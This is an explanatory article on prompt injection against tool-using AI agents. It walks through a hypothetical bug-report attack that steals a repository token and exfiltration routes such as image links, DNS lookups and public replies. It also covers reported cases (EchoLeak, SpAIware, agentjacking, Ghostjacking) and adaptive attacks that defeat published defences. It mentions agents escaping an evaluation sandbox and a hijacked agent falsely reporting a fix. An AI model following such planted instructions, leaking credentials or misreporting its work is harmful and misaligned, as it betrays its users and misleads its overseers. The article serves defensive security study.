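# Prompt injection and tool misuse in AI agents, and why a secure model does not make a secure agent

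## What are a tool-using agent and a prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text for the model to process, worded so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The first public examples, in 2022, made translation prompts and a Twitter bot produce silly or embarrassing sentences. Since then developers have connected language models to tools, which are functions that read a file, run a command or send a web request. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it call tools and feeds the results back to it. An attacker who steers an agent through prompt injection can steal a password or alter source code.

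Coding agents, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, read, write and run software. They are especially exposed to prompt injection because they routinely read files that other people wrote and run commands on someone's machine.

### The agent loop

Suppose the maintainers of a software project ask a coding agent to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with an account on the hosting site can file a report. The agent reads each new report, looks for older reports of the same bug, runs the software to see whether the bug occurs, attaches a label and writes a short reply. The maintainers have given the agent a shell (a tool that runs commands), network access, and a repository token, which is a credential that the hosting site accepts in place of a password.

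The software around the model is the harness. It assembles the model's input, checks and executes its tool calls, and stores its settings. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a bug-sorting agent would go through much the same steps:

1. The harness assembles the model's input, known as the prompt or context. In Codex this is a list of items: system and developer instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working directory, and the user's request. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. The system role ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant.
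2. The model generates text. This is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as "fetch report 412".
3. The harness checks the request against its settings, in some cases asks a person for approval, and executes the call. The model never touches a file or a network connection itself. It only emits text that describes an action.
4. The harness appends the tool's output, here the full text of report 412, to the context and queries the model again.

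The loop runs until the model answers without calling a tool, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before that happens. Each new prompt is the previous one with new material added at the end, so report 412 stays in the context while the agent works through reports 413 and 414 in the same conversation. It leaves only when the conversation outgrows the model's context window (the maximum number of tokens for one query) and the harness replaces the conversation with a condensed version, which may or may not preserve the request in the report.

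Some tools come with the harness and others come from outside, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. Where a tool comes from matters for security. For example, Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

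### One stream of tokens

Before the model processes the context, software converts it into a single sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model uses that sequence to compute a likely next token, then the one after it, and so on. Roles are also represented only by tokens, which mark the start and end of each stretch of text. Models learn in training to give more weight to text between system markers than to text between tool markers, but nothing in the computation enforces this. A sentence in a bug report can therefore influence the next token as strongly as a sentence from the maintainers.

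*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tried to measure how weak the markers can be. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's role from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. With the correct markers in place, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. That figure was 83 percent with all markers removed and 85 percent when the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, so the classification depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the markers.

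A classifier of this kind shows what can be read from a model's activations, but not what causes its behaviour. Ye and colleagues' other experiments provide some evidence about the cause. They gave agents a shell and a local file of secrets, asked them to summarise a web page, and hid in the page a fake user command to upload the file. This plain injection had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal) of 0 to 2 percent on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it reached 26 percent. When the hidden text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 percent. In a further test, they had another model reword such imitations, keeping the argument but dropping the characteristic phrasing, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. Injections can therefore fail even without an enforced boundary, as most of the plain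 ones did, but their success depends on how the model reads text that the attacker writes.

### The name, and the comparison with SQL injection

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence included an instruction to ignore the earlier directions and print a taunt. The model printed the taunt, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. The next day Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The company Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its paper *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and Willison (2025) credited the Twitter user @himbodhisattva with coining the term on 13 May 2022.

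Both @himbodhisattva and Willison had SQL injection in mind. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A carelessly written program might look up a user by pasting whatever name a visitor types directly into the text of a query. A visitor who types a quotation mark and then a command can end the name early and make the database run the command, which might delete a table. Goodside's translation prompt similarly joined a developer's instruction and a stranger's text.

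SQL injection can be reliably prevented with a prepared statement, also called a parameterised query. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the name, the database fixes the query's structure, and the name arrives separately as a value. The database then only compares the visitor's text with stored names, whatever characters it contains. Willison wanted the same for language models, with one parameter for the instruction and another for the data. OpenAI already offered a GPT-3 model with separate instruction and input fields, but injections in the input field still worked on it. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought the two-parameter solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the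 architecture language models then used.

A prepared statement works because the database engine treats commands and values differently, whereas a language model has no stage that separates them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". A developer can put untrusted text between tags and tell the model that it is data, which helps somewhat, but the tags and the explanation are only more tokens. David C thinks the comparison with SQL is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. He prefers to class prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged party induces a program to use its privileges on that party's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary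 confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it causes.

A second difficulty would remain even if someone found a way to separate instructions from data. Security researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere point out in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that it is often desirable for an agent to follow new instructions it finds during a task. A database never needs to execute a customer's name, but a good bug report contains steps to reproduce the bug (install this version, run this command), and the maintainers want their agent to carry them out. Labelling the report as data does not determine which of a stranger's instructions are safe to follow, so a person or a system still has to decide.

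None of this proves that models can never keep instructions and data apart. David C writes that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and the 2026 researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always evade defences inside the model. Willison was judging only current architectures.

### Indirect injection

In Goodside's examples, the attacker was the user, who typed text that overrode the developer's instructions. This is direct prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examines attacks by someone else, who has no access to the system but leaves text where a model is likely to retrieve it, and calls this indirect prompt injection. The text can be in a web page, an email or a comment in a code library. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's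 screening software to approve the candidate.

Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on three kinds of target. The first was a set of mock applications, some running on GPT-4, with prepared content and tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory. An injected email made the model forward the injection to the user's contacts, like a computer worm, and an injection that the model had saved to its memory affected it again in a new session. The second target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions hidden in a page's source made it persuade a user to reveal their name and then urge them to follow a link. At the time, Bing Chat ended a conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but it did not block the same prompt when it came from a page. Results were weaker on the third target, GitHub Copilot,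 then a code-completion product. Injections in code comments worked in small examples, but they were very sensitive to context and much less effective in larger applications.

These demonstrations did not include attack success rates, and they used models that are now more than three years old. They showed that the attack was possible against a deployed product, but they provide little evidence of how often it works today. The paper's central observation, that processing text retrieved from outside an application resembles running code written by a stranger, is less dated.

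One kind of attack falls between direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues mention attackers who insert a prompt into text that a user copies from a web page and pastes into a chatbot, so the user enters words that the attacker wrote.

### Jailbreaking, tool misuse and ordinary error

Writers often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking as well, which Willison (2024) criticised in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison defines jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. Prompt injection attacks an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, and an attack that doesn't involve this combination isn't prompt injection. Usage remains unsettled. The US standards institute NIST classified jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection, which Willison also criticised, and Ye and colleagues count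 a jailbreak as an injection when it imitates a higher-ranking role.

The narrower usage is worth keeping for agents because it distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking. A user who talks a model into writing malware against its developer's rules has jailbroken it. Prompt injection comes from someone else, such as a stranger whose bug report gets the agent to send a file to an outside address. A safety filter may not recognise that request as harmful, because developers send files to outside addresses every day.

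The second case is also tool misuse, which means that an agent uses a tool it is permitted to call for a purpose its user or operator did not intend. The bug-sorting agent has permission to run commands and reach the network, so the attacker does not need to bypass any access controls. An agent can cause the same harm with no attacker present, and may even run the same command, for example if it misreads a request and deletes the wrong branch of the code. But an attacker picks the most damaging action available and can reword and resubmit a failed attempt, so a low error rate in everyday use is poor evidence of safety under attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that agents may themselves exploit the systems meant to confine them. It cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped the isolation of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company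 that hosts AI models. The paper's security requirements aim to stop prohibited actions before they happen, whatever the cause.

### Terms from computer security

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the place where an agent's actions can be stopped the action boundary. It is the set of interfaces through which the agent reaches protected resources (files, commands, the network and stored state). For the bug-sorting agent, it includes the shell, the network connection and every request made with the repository token. A reference monitor is a component outside the model that permits or refuses each action at this boundary according to a stated policy. It works only if every action passes through it, which security engineers call complete mediation. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must operate correctly for the whole system to be secure. It includes the reference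 monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the operating system beneath them, but not the model.

Two rules are common in such policies. Least privilege gives a component only the permissions its task needs. For example, an agent that labels and answers bug reports doesn't need a token that can also change the code. Information-flow control labels data by source or sensitivity and restricts where labelled data may go. An agent may have good reason to read a private file and to use the network, but no good reason to send the file over the network. Permissions alone would allow that transfer, and information-flow control can block it.

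An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence under test, rather than taken from a fixed list of known attacks. A CI/CD pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, build and release software when code or comments arrive in a repository. Maintainers might well run the bug-sorting agent inside one, with nobody watching. DevOps-integrated security means building security checks into a team's routine for developing, testing, releasing, monitoring and updating software. Many outsiders who find a flaw practise coordinated disclosure, which means reporting it privately to the vendor and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay, much as Preamble did in 2022. The flaw may then receive a public identifier, called a CVE, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10.

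## How does text an agent reads become an action an attacker wanted?

Suppose an attacker wants the repository token that the bug-sorting agent holds. The attacker files an ordinary-looking bug report and minutes later has a copy of the token. For the attack to succeed, five things must all happen in between.

### From the bug report to the lost token

The attacker has to get their text into the model's context. That is easy here because anyone with an account can file a report and the maintainers have told the agent to read every new one. The attack would fail if the agent read only reports from people the maintainers had approved. Some agents open only what a search returns, so the attacker also has to write text that the search will select.

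Next, the model has to treat the request as part of its task. A direct order to reveal the token would probably fail, as Ye and colleagues' plain injections usually did. The attacker therefore presents the request as a step in reproducing the bug, such as running a script that collects details about the system, because the maintainers want the agent to carry out such steps. The attack fails if the model identifies the script as unnecessary or dangerous and declines to run it.

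Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, had much more success attacking a minimal agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent had five tools, including a shell and web requests, and no defences. When Goel planted instructions in repository files, it behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs. But Goel counted any action outside the task's scope as unsafe, even if it would not have helped an attacker, and ten runs of one simple agent cannot establish a general rate. Differences in the wording of the injections, the harness and the definition of success probably explain much of the gap between the two experiments.

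The model then has to request a tool call that does what the attacker wants, and the harness has to execute it. The bug-sorting agent has a shell, so one command is enough. If it could only attach labels and post replies, no wording of the bug report could make it run a script. The attack also fails if the harness refuses the command or a person rejects it at the approval prompt.

Once the script runs, it can steal only what it can reach. Programs often receive credentials through environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to each program it starts. If the harness keeps the repository token in an environment variable, every command in the shell can read it, although no command needs it to reproduce a bug. Goel calls this ambient authority, meaning that an agent's tools inherit the surrounding machine's credentials, network access and privileges. In Goel's test of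 this weakness, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs. If the maintainers kept the token in a separate program that only attaches labels and posts replies, the script would not find it.

Finally, the token has to reach somewhere the attacker can read it. The script can send it to an outside server, or the agent can include the script's output in its public reply. To stop both, the maintainers would have to block connections to unknown addresses and remove credentials from replies. The damage depends on the token's permissions. A token that can only label and answer reports allows some vandalism, while one that can change code lets the attacker put a backdoor into the next release. The token works until it expires or the maintainers revoke it.

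### The confused deputy

This attack needs no ordinary software bug. The hosting site accepted a report from a registered user, the shell ran a command for an authorised agent, and the network delivered a message. The attack is an example of the confused deputy problem, which is how David C classifies prompt injection. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held the billing records. A user told the compiler to save output to a file with the same name as the billing file. The user lacked permission to write to that file, but the compiler had it, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

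The operating system checked the program's permissions but not those of the person making the request. One remedy is to make the program act with the requester's permissions, which can work for an agent when the requester is its user. Goel describes a company-wide assistant that could fetch source code for an employee who has no right to see it, and suggests access tokens limited to that employee's permissions.

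It does not help with the planted bug report, because the attacker wants to use the maintainers' permissions. The harness would have to apply the stranger's permissions to any action that the stranger's text caused, but it receives only a tool call, with no record of whose text led to it.

### Ways in

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, sorts the entry points by the stage of the agent's work at which they occur. It also lists what each one requires, which is often little.

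| Way in | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Web page | A page, or a comment on someone else's page, that the agent opens |
| Email | The address of someone whose mail the agent reads |
| Document | A file that a user uploads, or one in a collection that the agent searches |
| Repository file | A project that a developer asks the agent to work on, or a contribution to one |
| Tool result | A way to write to the service behind the tool |
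| Stored memory | An earlier injection that made the agent save something |

Tool results are easy to overlook because the tool itself may be reliable, but a search tool or an error tracker returns whatever text strangers have published or submitted. Attackers can also write instructions into a tool's description or a plugin. Text that an agent saves to memory today can affect it weeks later, in a conversation where it reads nothing from outside.

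### Ways out

The most obvious way to send stolen data to an attacker is a web request, since the address alone can contain the data. An image link in the agent's answer can do the same without any tool call, even if the image is invisible. The user's browser or app usually fetches the image as soon as it displays the answer, and the server at that address receives whatever text the address contains.

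Name look-ups are a less obvious way to leak data. Before a computer contacts a site by name, it requests the site's numerical address from the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The query travels to a name server that the domain's owner controls. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data included in a made-up name under that domain, even if the computer never connects to a website.

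*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack of this kind on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions hidden in a code file made the agent read secrets, such as keys to online services, from a settings file and pass them to ping, a command that looks up a machine's name and then tests whether the machine is reachable. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but Anthropic had mistakenly allowed ping to run without it. Anthropic later removed ping from the list of commands that run automatically.

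An agent can also publish the data itself. *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attack that security researcher Elad Meged ran against software vendors' own repositories. A bot followed commands in a planted bug report and posted their output to the public thread. An agent can also leak data through a commit (a saved change to a repository) if the attacker can read the repository. Blocking unknown addresses would not stop either method, because the agent needs access to the hosting site for its normal work.

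### Counting the paths

Any source the agent reads can combine with any exit through which data can leave, so the number of possible paths is the number of sources multiplied by the number of exits. Suppose the bug-sorting agent reads only bug reports, and data can leave through its public replies or the shell's network connection, which makes 1 × 2 = 2 paths. If the maintainers connect an email account, the agent gains a source (the inbox) and an exit (sent mail), which makes 2 × 3 = 6. Adding an error tracker that the agent can only read brings the total to 3 × 3 = 9, and adding a team chat where it can read and post brings it to 4 × 4 = 16.

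So three more tools have increased the number of paths eightfold. With *s* sources and *e* exits, a tool that is both adds *s* + *e* + 1 paths, so each such tool adds more than the one before. These paths are only possible attacks, since the harness may block some of them. But a team that reviews each new tool in isolation will miss most of the combinations.

### The lethal trifecta

The product falls to zero if the agent has no untrusted sources or no exits. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) proposes a similar rule, that an attacker can steal data from an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

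The rule leaves out two stages of the bug-report attack, whether the model accepts the request and which tool it chooses. A developer can therefore apply it to a list of tools without estimating how often the model will follow an injected instruction. It is still harder to apply than it looks, because people can fail to recognise a way for data to leave, as the ping case shows, and memory can carry an instruction from a session with untrusted content into a later one with private data.

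The trifecta also covers only data theft. If the maintainers removed every secret and every connection except the one to the repository, a planted report could still make the agent close all the open reports as duplicates or, if its permissions allowed, delete a branch of the code. Such an attack needs only untrusted content and permission to make a harmful change. Dehghantanha lists other goals attackers may have that require no leak, such as unauthorised payments and running up a company's computing bill.

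Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an attack that Tenet Security demonstrated in August 2026. Cloudflare's firewall blocks malicious web requests and copies them word for word into a log, so an attacker can plant text in the log by sending a request that the firewall will block. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads the planted text, changes the company's DNS records so that its domain points to the attacker, and reports the problem as resolved. Tenet claims this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code with Cloudflare's recommended setup.

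The redirected email and web traffic could expose private data later, but the agent does not have to read or send any itself. An agent that only reviews logs does not need to change DNS records, and without that permission the attack would fail. The trifecta is therefore a good test for data theft, but developers also have to ask what an agent that reads untrusted text can change.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, chats and company documents. In June 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, published EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that did not require the victim to click on anything.

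The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the model, phrased as if for the employee. The email never mentions AI or Copilot, and Microsoft's filter for injected prompts did not catch it. Later the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search puts the email into the same context as internal documents. The attacker can make the search more likely to retrieve the email by covering many subjects in it. The instructions then make the model write the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image.

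Copilot had two safeguards against this last step. It removed outside links from the model's answers but missed links written in a less common format. The browser also loaded images only from an approved list of sites, but that list included Microsoft services that would fetch another address on request. The image request went to one of those services, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

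Microsoft fixed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711, severity score 9.3) on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said the flaw had affected no customers. The model didn't have to call a tool to send the data. It wrote an answer, and the browser sent the data while displaying it. A developer looking for ways data can leave an agent therefore has to check the software that displays the agent's answers as well as its tools.

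### SpAIware

Security researcher Johann Rehberger published an earlier attack, SpAIware, in September 2024. It also used an invisible image, but one injection was enough to leak every later conversation. The attack exploited ChatGPT's memory, which saves information about the user and adds it to the context of later conversations.

The attack began when a user of the ChatGPT app for macOS had it read a web page or document containing a prompt injection. The injection made the model save a "memory" containing an instruction to include an invisible image in every reply and put the user's messages in the image's address. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, even in new chats, because ChatGPT loaded the memory there too.

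*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to several failures. Text from a third party could change a store meant for the user's own preferences, the app could contact any server at any time, and nothing stopped information from the user's memories from reaching an untrusted server. OpenAI had already restricted such image links in the web version of ChatGPT, and it extended the restriction to the macOS app in September 2024. This blocked that route for sending data out, but Rehberger warned that a web page or document could still make ChatGPT save false memories, and he advised users to review what it had stored.

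### Agentjacking through Sentry

In June 2026, Tenet Security published an attack on coding agents called agentjacking. The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, code in the page can send Sentry a report using a key contained in the page. Anyone with the key can send reports but not read them, and Sentry describes the key as safe to publish. An attacker can copy it and send a made-up error.

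Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains how such an error leads an agent to run code. The attacker formats part of the error to look like Sentry's advice on resolving it. When a developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server. The agent takes the advice as genuine and runs a software package the attacker chose, with the developer's permissions. The package could read cloud keys, repository credentials and anything else the developer can access. The attack fails if the developer has not connected the agent to Sentry, or if the harness or the developer stops the command.

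Tenet ran its tests with a package it controlled. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that AI assistants at more than 100 organisations ran the package, and the technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when their prompts included instructions to ignore untrusted data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

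Tenet's success rate of 85 percent is hard to interpret. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as the rate "against injected errors" in controlled tests on over 100 organisations, but the press coverage doesn't give the number of attempts or the results for individual agents. It is also unclear whether "over 100" counts the organisations that Tenet tested or, as in Hackread's account, those where an agent ran the package. If Tenet counted only errors that an agent read, an attacker who sent fake errors to random companies would succeed much less often. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable public keys, but the attack works only if someone there also lets an agent read Sentry errors and run commands.

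Tenet has a commercial interest in these results because it specialises in securing AI agents, and its post concludes that the attack can now be caught only in the agent while it runs. Riley (2026) reported the company's launch eight days after the post, in *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents*. The mechanism is credible, since Sentry acknowledged the problem, but the 85 percent figure needs an independent test with a published number of attempts.

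Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry declined to fix the underlying problem, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific string of text. Another attacker could use different text. Sentry has a point, because error reports have to contain text from outside, and Sentry does not control what an agent does with it. The Next Web adds that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation carry the same risk.

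### Attacks in the wild

EchoLeak, SpAIware and agentjacking were all demonstrations by researchers, although Tenet's package did run at real organisations. Many other published flaws in agents also come from researchers' demonstrations. For example, The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) describes a weakness in six coding assistants and reports no sign that anyone has used it in a real attack.

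There is some evidence of real attacks. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent. Days earlier, a researcher had shown that a planted issue title could manipulate the project's issue-sorting bot and expose the credentials for publishing releases.

Manifold Security, another AI security company, keeps a list of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. Monsanto's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* puts the total at 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, or about four a month. They range from sandbox escapes to supply-chain compromises, so the total is not a count of prompt injections.

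The true number of incidents could be much higher. The companies on Manifold's list took a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclosure, so the most recent incidents are probably missing. Successful injections may also be hard to detect. Tenet points out that the developer has authorised every action in its attack, so security software that looks for unauthorised behaviour would not flag any of them. A company that discovers a stolen token may never learn that an agent leaked it.

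Criminals may also have rarely used prompt injection so far because phishing and stolen passwords still work well enough. The public record cannot show how much the small number of known attacks is due to poor detection rather than few attempts.

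## How well can a model be trained or filtered to resist injected instructions?

The planted bug report does no harm if the model declines to run the attacker's script. Developers make refusal more likely by training the model to rank instructions by source or to prefer the user's task over an injected one. They also add separate detectors that screen what the agent reads or is about to do. These defences work well against attacks their developers have already seen, but much less well against an attacker who can study the defences and try again.

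### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine, because the model gives a stranger's web page as much authority as the developer's instructions. The paper proposes training the model to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict.

This training improves how the model handles conflicts between instructions, so it does little when the model fails to detect one. When a model is asked to sort bug reports, an injected order to delete the repository plainly conflicts with the request, but an order to run a script that reproduces the bug looks like part of the job.

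The ranking also relies on the harness to label each piece of text correctly. If the harness puts a stranger's text in the system role, the training makes matters worse, because the model has learned to give that role more influence. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) therefore treats correct labelling as a security requirement. It cites ChatInject, an attack that forges role markers inside a tool's output. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attacker may not need forged markers if the text imitates the style of a trusted role.

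Early versions of the hierarchy were also coarse. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the 2024 work trained GPT-3.5 on made-up conflicts among three levels, and that no published method had used more than four. The 2026 paper uses five levels and accounts for the severity of each violation, so a tool output that overrides the platform's safety rules counts as worse than one that overrides a lower-level instruction.

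### Preference training

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same input. In one example, the user asks for a Python function, and the accompanying data describes the function's job, checking whether a number is prime. SecAlign adds an unrelated question about dinosaurs to the data. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected one answers the dinosaur question.

The training method is direct preference optimisation. For an input *x* with preferred answer *a* and rejected answer *b*, it increases

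log [π(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)] − log [π(*b*|*x*) / π₀(*b*|*x*)]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training assigns to it. The quantity grows when the model becomes more likely to do the user's task or less likely to follow the injection. A program can make the pairs by joining pieces of text, so nobody has to label examples. About 90 percent of the simulated attacks only add an instruction. The other 10 percent put a fake answer before the instruction, so that the original task appears finished.

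SecAlign cut the success rate of handwritten attacks to nearly zero, according to *May I have your Attention?* (2025). It did almost as well against GCG, an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to find effective strings of tokens. The paper then broke SecAlign and an earlier defence, StruQ, with attacks designed around the models' architecture.

Another weakness is that the dinosaur question has nothing to do with the user's request, whereas a competent attacker's instruction looks like one of the steps the bug-sorting agent is supposed to follow.

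### Detectors

An input detector is usually a small classifier that reads outside text before the main model does and estimates whether it contains an injection. Its developers train it to separate harmless text from known attacks, then choose a threshold score above which it blocks text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate emails and bug reports. A new attack that resembles ordinary business correspondence may pass at any practical threshold.

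Other detectors screen actions. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a guard model to check the agent's proposed tool call before it runs, so the guard can judge the action even if the text that prompted it looks innocent. It can still block legitimate actions or allow harmful ones, because the same email may be a leak in one task and what the user wanted in another. The paper tests the guard on AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a guard that blocks everything suggested by outside text will fail many tasks.

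### Tests and competitions

Researchers have tested many of these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated environments in which an agent handles office email and files, a bank account, travel bookings or a team's Slack chat. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the calendar to an outside server.

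The planted text appears where a stranger's text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether it sent the email or moved the money, so no language model has to judge the result. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains these checks and counts over 900 combinations of tasks and attacks.

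Researchers report utility, the share of user tasks an agent completes, alongside the attack success rate. Either figure alone can mislead, since an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no user tasks.

AgentDojo supplies fixed attack texts, which its developers acknowledged were relatively simple. In public red-teaming competitions, participants have permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. They write their own injections and revise them after each failure. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large competition for indirect injection. The security company Gray Swan AI worked on it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British governments' AI institutes.

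### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence they target. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

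Each attack repeats a loop of proposing texts, scoring how close each comes to success, and revising the best ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways.

- **Gradients.** An algorithm calculates which changes to the tokens would make the desired output more likely. The researchers consider this unreliable for language models and used it against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacker model writes a text, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training then adjusts the attacker model towards whatever worked.
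- **Search.** Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising earlier attempts, and another model scores each result from 1 to 10. The attack can use up to 800 queries per scenario.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed each text.

Seven of the defences can be added to an existing agent and tested on AgentDojo. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PromptGuard, Protect AI, Model Armor and PIGuard are detectors. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the outputs as containing an injection.

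The results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model were as follows, in percent:

| Defence | User tasks completed | Success of AgentDojo's fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 28 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 21 | 95 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 26 | 94 |
| Protect AI | 39 | 15 | 90 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 |
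| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 |

PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed barely half as many tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard stopped almost no attacks and hardly reduced utility, so the paper's statement that all the detectors substantially reduce utility does not fit it.

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a later model trained in a similar way to SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, but the search attack raised it to 96 percent. The reinforcement learning attack beat StruQ in every case tested, often by imitating a system message. It also succeeded 100 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and 98 percent of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the input, and flags the input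 if the model fails. The attack got past it by redefining the terms of the user's task, so the model did the attacker's task and still repeated the word.

The attacks on MELON show that knowing how a defence works can help an attacker considerably. The search attack succeeded in 76 percent of scenarios on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker did not know about MELON. Once given the details of the method, the attacker began to write injections that told the model to behave differently if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

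At least one human participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search attack succeeded in 69 percent of them. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because many participants attempted each scenario and the search ran only once.

These figures apply to a determined attacker. The fixed attack tries one text per scenario, whereas the search counts as successful if any of up to 800 queries works. When attacking a detector, the attacker also received its confidence score, which a product might not reveal. The AgentDojo experiments used only 80 scenarios, and results varied considerably from run to run.

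Some defences also appear to help. On GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios without a defence, 47 percent with Spotlighting and 49 percent with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to overcome that resistance too, but they did not test this. They left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attack would inevitably fail in most scenarios.

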